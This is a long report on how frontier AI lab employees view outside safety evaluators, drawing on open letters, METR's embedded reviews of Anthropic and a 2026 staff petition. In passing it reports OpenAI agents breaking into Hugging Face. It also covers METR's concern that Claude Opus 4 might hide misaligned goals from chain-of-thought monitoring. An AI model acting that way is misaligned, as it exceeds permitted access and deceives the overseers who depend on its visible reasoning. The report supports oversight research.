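Several of the best-known signers risked little with their employers. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, whose chief executive had already written that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, backed the bill. Jan Leike, a former leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, had moved to Anthropic. Kokotajlo no longer worked in the industry. The 37 people who publicly disagreed with their own company's position are better evidence of conviction.

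The letter they signed is less clearly about outside evaluation. In the passage that Axios quotes, the signers called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their own models for severe harms and add reasonable safeguards. The letter did not mention third-party audits. Someone could have signed mainly for the whistleblower protections, which would have directly benefited lab staff, without having an opinion on auditors.

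OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. In August, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who signed both letters, objected that OpenAI claimed to follow most of the bill's requirements voluntarily already. If so, the company largely opposed being legally required to follow them.

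Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent opponent of SB 1047 among lab staff. The Nation (2024) quotes him asking in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also argued that it could kill open-source AI, which mattered to Meta because the company let others download its models. Opponents mainly complained about liability, open models and state regulation, so a person could reject the bill and still want outside auditors.

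Lab staff seem not to have written a letter against the bill. That doesn't show that most of them favoured it, because employees of OpenAI, Google or Meta who agreed with their company could leave the lobbying to it.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) listed more than 120 lab employees among the bill's supporters, along with unions and Hollywood artists.

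A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) highlighted its protection for whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks, which was the provision closest to what the Right to Warn signers had requested. The law firm ZwillGen noted that SB 53 left out SB 1047's annual third-party audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

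### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and later began working full-time on outside auditing. He explained publicly that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry, that he no longer had time for research he considered important, and that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from those with a financial interest in an AI company.

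Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he did not leave as a whistleblower. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this view controversial. His complaint about bias applies to any employee who comments on their own lab's safety, even an honest one, and is one of the main arguments for using outside evaluators.

Brundage then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops and promotes standards for auditing frontier labs but does not carry out audits itself. It launched publicly in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper he co-wrote that proposes four levels of audit.

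AVERI said at its launch that its donors included current and former employees of frontier labs, none of them executives. Brundage described them as insiders who want more accountability. Reports of staff donations accurately reflect what AVERI said, but outsiders can't check much more than that, because AVERI did not disclose how much of the roughly $7.5 million it had raised by then came from lab staff, how many of them had given, or where they worked.

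If current staff did donate to AVERI, that is in some ways better evidence of support for outside auditing than signing a letter about a bill. A donation costs money and specifically supports outside auditing, and a private donor gains no credit with colleagues. But AVERI's statement would be true even if there were only a few donors, all from one lab.

### Leavers, stayers and the letter to reinstate Sam Altman

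People who have left a lab can speak more freely than current staff, but they also differ from current staff in other ways. Some left because they disagreed with the company, so a group of leavers probably contains more critics than the workforce does. Their knowledge also goes out of date, and many have new interests. For example, Leike joined a competitor, and Brundage runs an institute that exists to promote auditing.

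Some employees still fear speaking openly after they leave. Two former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously, nearly two weeks after the company had promised to release most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. The two may have had mutual non-disparagement clauses, which OpenAI did not withdraw, or they may have worried about finding another job in a small industry.

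For people who stay, the risk of signing depends on what their managers want. That risk was much lower for Fortune's "Pacing the Frontier" signers in 2026, who joined several lab leaders, than for the 15 OpenAI employees who opposed company policy on SB 1047. When managers want signatures, the danger is instead that people sign things they don't fully believe.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 95% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman a few days earlier. Many employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis to end quickly, because they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

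Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, did not sign the letter and later spoke of pressure to sign. Mowshowitz, who summarises his account, concluded that the 95% is meaningless if staff signed to protect themselves. That goes too far, because Altman was popular, the board had barely explained its decision, and a majority may well have wanted him back without any pressure. But the letter can't show whether that majority was 60% or 90%.

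A missing signature can also mislead. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but he did not sign, partly because he wanted stronger oversight and the letter did not demand that the new board be independent. Anyone counting signatures would have wrongly assumed he opposed the letter's main demand.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. By his account, the company had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about its poor security, and later told him that the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. The official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed the confidential parts. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns, but only his account is public in any detail.

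Whichever version is right, his colleagues learned that they could be dismissed for sharing a document with outside researchers. That could reasonably have made them more careful about talking to an evaluator. More than two years later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that also involved contact with outsiders.

About 95% of OpenAI staff signed the letter to reinstate Altman, and roughly 1% signed the letter on SB 1047 ten months later. Much of the gap probably comes from the risk of signing, since the first letter supported the man who was about to run the company again and the second opposed the company's position. The letters also addressed different issues, and the organisers of the second may never have reached most employees. The 1% is best read as a minimum for support for the bill at OpenAI, while the 95% could be well above the share who freely wanted Altman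 back.

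## Anthropic and METR, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support, so few of its staff had to choose between the bill and their employer. METR's published reviews are better evidence of how they treat evaluators, because they describe what METR asked for and how Anthropic's staff responded. METR had complained that labs shared too little, but about two years later it had six people in Anthropic's offices with company laptops.

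### Too few evaluators or too little access

In 2024, Anthropic staff and outside critics argued online about why labs did so little third-party evaluation. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the most urgent safety problem the company could not solve directly was the lack of widely respected outside organisations that could judge safety questions competently. He supported third-party evaluation but thought there were not enough good evaluators.

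METR agreed in part. It was short of people and could not promise every top lab a thorough evaluation at short notice, and it accepted that this was annoying for the labs. But it thought labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. METR called it "pretty misleading" to suggest that Anthropic would love to try more outside oversight but could find nobody useful to do it.

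METR also said it could comment on a lab's safety policy, go through a checklist of good practice, or place an employee inside a lab to observe, any of which would take little of its time. If a lab joined a formal arrangement and METR then lacked the staff to run a test, METR expected both to say publicly that the missed test was METR's fault.

Anthropic tried versions of the checklist and the embedded employee within two years. METR may have grown since then, but neither trial needed a large team, so METR seems to have been mostly right about the bottleneck.

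### The 2025 review of sabotage risk

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has an appendix on how the two organisations worked together.

METR's team read the unredacted report and an unredacted critique of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also got sample data from earlier alignment tests and could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and explain why.

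METR wanted to compare these answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately and interview them one to one.

By the time it published, METR had interviewed one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers. METR doesn't say how many employees volunteered. Very few may have come forward, or many may have and METR ran out of time, so the single interview is poor evidence of either enthusiasm or reluctance among staff.

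A follow-up question in the checklist was more productive. It was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR does not explain how the first answer came about. Most likely, whoever filled in the checklist did not know something that colleagues knew or could have looked up. Deliberate deception is less likely, because Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself and later published information on the subject.

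The correction affected METR's conclusions. One of its three remaining "significant" disagreements with the report was that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without ever mentioning them in writing, especially if training had discouraged it from writing about them. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR had to take the company's word for this, as it did for Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the models.

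A nondisclosure agreement still gave Anthropic the right to check the review before publication. Anthropic made no changes. METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. Because METR's conclusion was favourable, this case does not show whether that understanding would hold if relations were strained.

### A staff survey and an employee's initiative

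METR's next major review, in May 2026, was much less comfortable for Anthropic. The company had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. That argument relied largely on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model.

METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the 16-person sample, as a "no".

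METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended reading the original. In 2025, by contrast, it had published only its assessment of the final draft, after Anthropic had dealt with many of its criticisms.

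In March 2026, before that review came out, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal safeguards in an embedded exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, an Anthropic staff member initiated this collaboration separately from the work on the report.

This is some of the best evidence of staff support at any lab, because the idea seems to have come from the employee and not from a manager. METR doesn't give the person's name or position, though, and "staff member" could mean a junior engineer or a head of department. The exercise also needed approval from people who could have refused it, so it shows that one employee wanted METR there and that those people approved it. Outsiders know less than that about most labs.

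METR thanked employees of all four companies in the risk report, but it has reason to be polite about them because, as it admitted, its work depends on strong relationships with those companies. If some employees had been obstructive, METR probably would not have said so in a public report.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's pledge

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his view that the two companies were preoccupied with beating each other. He wrote in the post that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic grants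 outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so he may have given up a lot of money. Unlike the people who left OpenAI before May 2024, he gave up equity he had not yet earned, and there is no sign that Anthropic used it to keep him quiet.

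Several current employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. Anthropic staff in 2026 evidently felt safer speaking under their own names, at least on this subject. But Amodei has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so agreeing with Coxon about them hardly challenged management. If an employee publicly criticised a redaction or the choice of an evaluator, that would be stronger evidence that staff feel safe disagreeing with the company.

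Coxon clearly made a personal sacrifice by resigning, but did so over the speed of AI development, not outside evaluation. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic can report how fast the company is moving but has no power to slow it down.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every frontier lab give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

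Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under the pledge, evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could talk directly to employees. They would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but Amodei wrote that it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

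His argument was that Anthropic's own reports could not be enough, however long. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The mistaken checklist answer of 2025 suggests that a company can also leave something out because the people writing the report don't know about it.

Infobae notes that Amodei agreed with nearly every point of Coxon's diagnosis but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. The only step Anthropic would take without waiting for others was to allow outside scrutiny.

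Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, but Amodei didn't mention him, and METR staff had already been working at Anthropic for a month on a different project. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. METR later began investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

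Amodei compared the new evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues that the comparison fails. He says that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

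Karpf is right about the difference in power, since METR can neither fine Anthropic nor stop it from releasing a model. METR can still embarrass the company by publishing what it finds, so the rules on publication are unusually important.

### Accenture

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which would include testing models and their safeguards. Accenture would also contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

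The choice drew criticism because Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Tom's Guide traces their joint business group to a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic would also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic acknowledged that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, took this as an admission that the arrangement was not how evaluation should work.

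On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, a frontier lab should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

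Accenture would seem to fail the second condition. But it might pass the test Anthropic set in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm as large as Accenture could have a valuable contract with Anthropic without depending on it. The researchers' condition is safer, because a firm may want to keep a client it doesn't depend on.

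Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also questioned METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. These ties are harder to judge than a contract. People who work on AI safety often know each other, which may help an evaluator get candid answers from staff but also make it more awkward to publish a harsh report about them.

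The views of Anthropic's staff on hiring Accenture are unknown. An employee could be enthusiastic about METR and dismissive of a commercial partner, or the other way round, and a survey question about "third-party evaluators" would not capture the difference.

### The October terms

Anthropic's negotiators were less generous than Amodei's essay suggested. The week the company announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

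No Anthropic employee seems to have argued publicly against giving METR access, but someone at the company wanted more control over publication than it eventually got. The reports don't identify who. It could have been lawyers, executives, or researchers worried about their training methods.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also described three tiers of evaluator:

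| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Named evaluator, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Anthropic also said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator to be named, therefore had less access than METR by October.

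Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. According to CNA's longer report, METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of a model). A shorter CNA report instead lists these as categories Anthropic may redact. The difference matters because an evaluator can take account of evidence it has seen, even if it can't publish it.

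The term most relevant to staff is informal. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story. This goes further than the 2025 arrangement, which let METR contact employees privately to schedule interviews. An employee can now mention something to a METR researcher working nearby, and can cite the company's encouragement if a manager later asks why.

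The company's encouragement may not be enough for an employee with bad news, whose manager could still hold the conversation against them. A cautious employee would also want to know whether METR can keep a source confidential when only a few people could have known a particular fact.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. Krell expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to leave some important ones unread. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement "the best news I've seen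 all week".

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the work behind METR's next report, which answered a single question, at about two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, or some 28 person-weeks. At that rate, six people could manage roughly ten such investigations a year if they did nothing else. That would be enough to cover several of the largest risks at Anthropic but not to audit the whole company, so Krell's criticism seems fair.

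### The November report and its redactions

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took no payment and held about 15 interviews with staff, compared with one in 2025. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

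METR also ran informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure warrants the same caution METR urged in May about Anthropic's own survey. But the polls and interviews suggest that a fair number of employees were willing to answer an outsider's questions about their work.

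Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

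Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and that the project illustrated why evaluators are a good idea. He acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it and worsen the risks that concerned METR.

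McCandlish gave the most detailed public defence of outside evaluation by a named Anthropic insider, and in it he also defended limiting what the evaluator may publish. His safety argument for those limits is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be useful to every other lab. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, as he acknowledged. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more without seeing the redacted text.

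The redactions did not break the October terms. McCandlish explained that the project had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, and the project's agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Under the October terms, Anthropic would have to fit each redaction into a narrow category. The model architecture category might cover some of what Anthropic removed, but probably not everything that could help a competitor.

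METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic about the company's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, from her reading of the new report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against that policy.

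## Who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, by employer

METR's reviews describe how staff at one company dealt with one evaluator. The largest public record for comparing labs seems to be a July 2026 petition that more than 1,300 AI company employees signed. The petition was about the speed of AI development, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the signers think about outside evaluation.

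### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and "strengthen oversight". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

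The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

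Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode AI co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Unlike that bill, the petition does not ask for third-party audits.

It is unclear how the organisers checked that signers worked where they claimed. They knew the real name of at least one signer they listed under a pseudonym. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes roon, an OpenAI employee who signed with a real name and found that the organisers had listed the pseudonym instead because they thought it was "cooler". Colleagues would probably notice a false name, but they can't check an entry that gives only "Anonymous" and an employer. The organisers also interpreted "employees of frontier AI companies"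 loosely, since the list includes a consultant to Anthropic and a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

The petition had 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day it became public. Most must have signed earlier, while staff were circulating it privately. The count reached 1,293 by the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later gave a total of 1,386. Publicity after the launch therefore added only 22% to the first-day count.

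### The first 1,134 signers

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the full list of signers and its 70 public comments, saved by a GitHub user on the evening of the launch. The table gives the signers by employer. The figures for anonymous signers come from a hand count and could be off by one or two.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Anonymous | Left a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
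| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | about 127 (24%) | 22 (4%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | about 58 (18%) | 15 (5%) |
| Google | 191 | 17% | about 67 (35%) | 16 (8%) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | about 11 (18%) | 14 (23%) |
| Others | 18 | 2% | 3 (17%) | 3 (17%) |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 267 (24%) | 70 (6%) |

The other signers came from companies such as Thinking Machines, Inherent and Microsoft. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was the only conspicuous absence.

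The petition reached a much wider range of staff than the 2023 GovAI survey. Recruiters, salespeople and network engineers signed it, as did many people who work on making models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". His signature shows that people outside safety teams also worry about AI, but it doesn't show whether he would want an evaluator reading his team's messages.

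### Anonymous signers

Google's staff were the most likely to withhold their names. The gap between Google and each of the other three labs is unlikely to be due to chance, though Meta's figure is based on only 11 people.

Fear of the employer is one possible reason. It fits Google, which did not endorse the petition and, when asked about it, said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Employees could not tell from that reply whether managers approved of the petition.

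Fear is a poor explanation for Anthropic, though, because its chief executive signed by name and a larger share of its staff stayed anonymous than at OpenAI. It doesn't fit Meta well either. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg complained, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Yet more than four in five of Meta's signers gave their names.

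People also have reasons to stay anonymous that are unrelated to their managers. They may want to avoid online abuse or keep a future employer from finding their name on a petition. An immigrant may be wary of lobbying the US government in public.

The figures also leave out anyone too frightened to sign even anonymously. At a lab where staff were very afraid, perhaps only senior or unusually confident people would sign, and most of them would use their names. A low share of anonymous signatures could therefore mean either that staff feel safe or that frightened staff did not sign.

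Swante Scholz of Google, who signed by name, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophic risks "much more likely". None of the five anonymous commenters criticised their own employer so directly. About 270 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier by name, whereas no one working there at the time put their name to the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which was much riskier to sign.

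### Signing rates

Anthropic had the most signers even though it is smaller than OpenAI. Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, worked out signing rates on the evening of 28 July, and Mowshowitz reproduced them. He took headcounts from LinkedIn and counted signers with a text search of the petition's website, so Trask's signer counts are slightly higher than those in the saved list.

The first three rates in the table below are his. The next two are Google's signers as a share of the whole workforce of its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta's signers as a share of Meta's whole workforce, based on the headcounts Alphabet and Meta reported for the end of 2024.

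| Signers and workforce | Signers | Headcount | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI, all staff | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google signers, Google DeepMind staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Google signers, all Alphabet staff | 199 | about 183,000 | 0.11% |
| Meta, all staff | 62 | about 74,000 | 0.08% |

Anthropic would still have the highest signing rate even if these headcounts were far off. LinkedIn's figures come from people's own profiles, so they can include contractors and former employees. But OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, a third of the LinkedIn figure.

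Google's signing rate depends almost entirely on which employees are included in the headcount. Trask seems to have used Google DeepMind's headcount alone, but the petition lists nearly everyone from the company as "Google", and some of them work elsewhere, including a security officer at Google Cloud. The true rate for Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. The rate for Alphabet as a whole is far lower, but most of its employees work on things like advertising and maps, and the petition may never have reached them.

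Meta's signing rate is also hard to estimate. Its 62 signers include data engineers and at least one person who works on virtual reality, so neither the headcount of the whole company nor that of its AI division is quite the right comparison. If all 62 came from a group of fewer than about 3,200 people, Meta's rate would be higher than Google DeepMind's, so it is uncertain which of the two labs ranks higher.

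Comparing only technical staff would be fairer, because a lab with a large sales force will have a low overall rate even if many of its researchers sign. There are no good public figures for technical headcount. Still, if every signer were technical, OpenAI's rate would match Anthropic's only if it had 64 technical employees for every 100 at Anthropic. That is very unlikely, because OpenAI has almost twice as many employees overall. Google DeepMind is probably at least as research-heavy as OpenAI, so counting only technical staff probably wouldn't move it into second place.

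Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, made a more generous estimate. She guessed that the 1,386 signers were about 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. At that share, the labs would have between 13,860 and 17,325 employees in total.

Trask's headcounts for the three companies add up to 26,259. Dividing the 1,386 signers by that total gives 5.3%, which is too high because the signers include Meta employees and the total doesn't include Meta's staff. Trask's own figure for the three companies was about 4%.

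Wang's figure of 8 to 10% may refer only to researchers and engineers. If the 1,386 signatories were 8 to 10% of that group, it would number 13,860 to 17,325, or 53 to 66% of the staff in Trask's count, which is a believable share for technical employees. But the calculation should leave out the recruiters and salespeople who signed and add Meta's technical staff to the total. Both changes lower the percentage, so 8 to 10% is probably too high for technical staff too, though not wildly. It is about right for Anthropic's whole workforce.

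Many staff may never have seen the petition, so low signing rates don't show that most opposed it. Senior people seem to have signed at a higher rate than their colleagues. Mowshowitz thought that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed, and that the organisers had concentrated on them.

### What the comments mention

Signers could add a comment, and 70 had done so by the evening of the launch. None of them mentioned audits or outside evaluators. Three mentioned verification, and one of them also mentioned independent scrutiny.

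Brandon Houghton of OpenAI came closest to addressing independent safety evaluation. He warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems "beyond independent scrutiny". He wanted oversight to be measurable and verifiable while protecting sensitive data. Labs and evaluators face much the same problem when they negotiate access and redactions.

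Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that effective governance needs "rigorous, transparent, and verifiable evaluations" of frontier systems, but did not specify who should carry them out. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted verifiable coordination between countries, starting with more openness within the US about how companies train models, use them internally and protect against their risks. A company could provide that information itself, or an evaluator could check it.

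A few others distrusted the industry's ability to regulate itself. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding rules because the risks were too great to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone". Prakash Murugesan of Meta thought no single private entity should be trusted with the guardrails. Both might welcome outside evaluators, but Surraco could reasonably object that a lab's decision to invite them is also a voluntary commitment.

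Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". An outside evaluator would face the same limit as the lab's own staff.

The lack of comments about evaluators is weak evidence either way, because the petition didn't mention them. It was about speed, so signers would naturally comment on that, and about a third of the 70 mentioned a race or rivalry between labs or countries.

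A stronger argument for a connection is that a slowdown would work only if each company could trust that its rivals were also slowing down, which somebody outside the companies would have to check. Nolan cites experts who think the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. An employee who supports such a scheme has in effect accepted some outside inspection. But the inspectors might be government officials who measure how much computing power a lab uses for training, without testing its models or asking its staff whether the safeguards work.

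### Disagreements among signers

The signers disagreed about how much danger there was and what to do about it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

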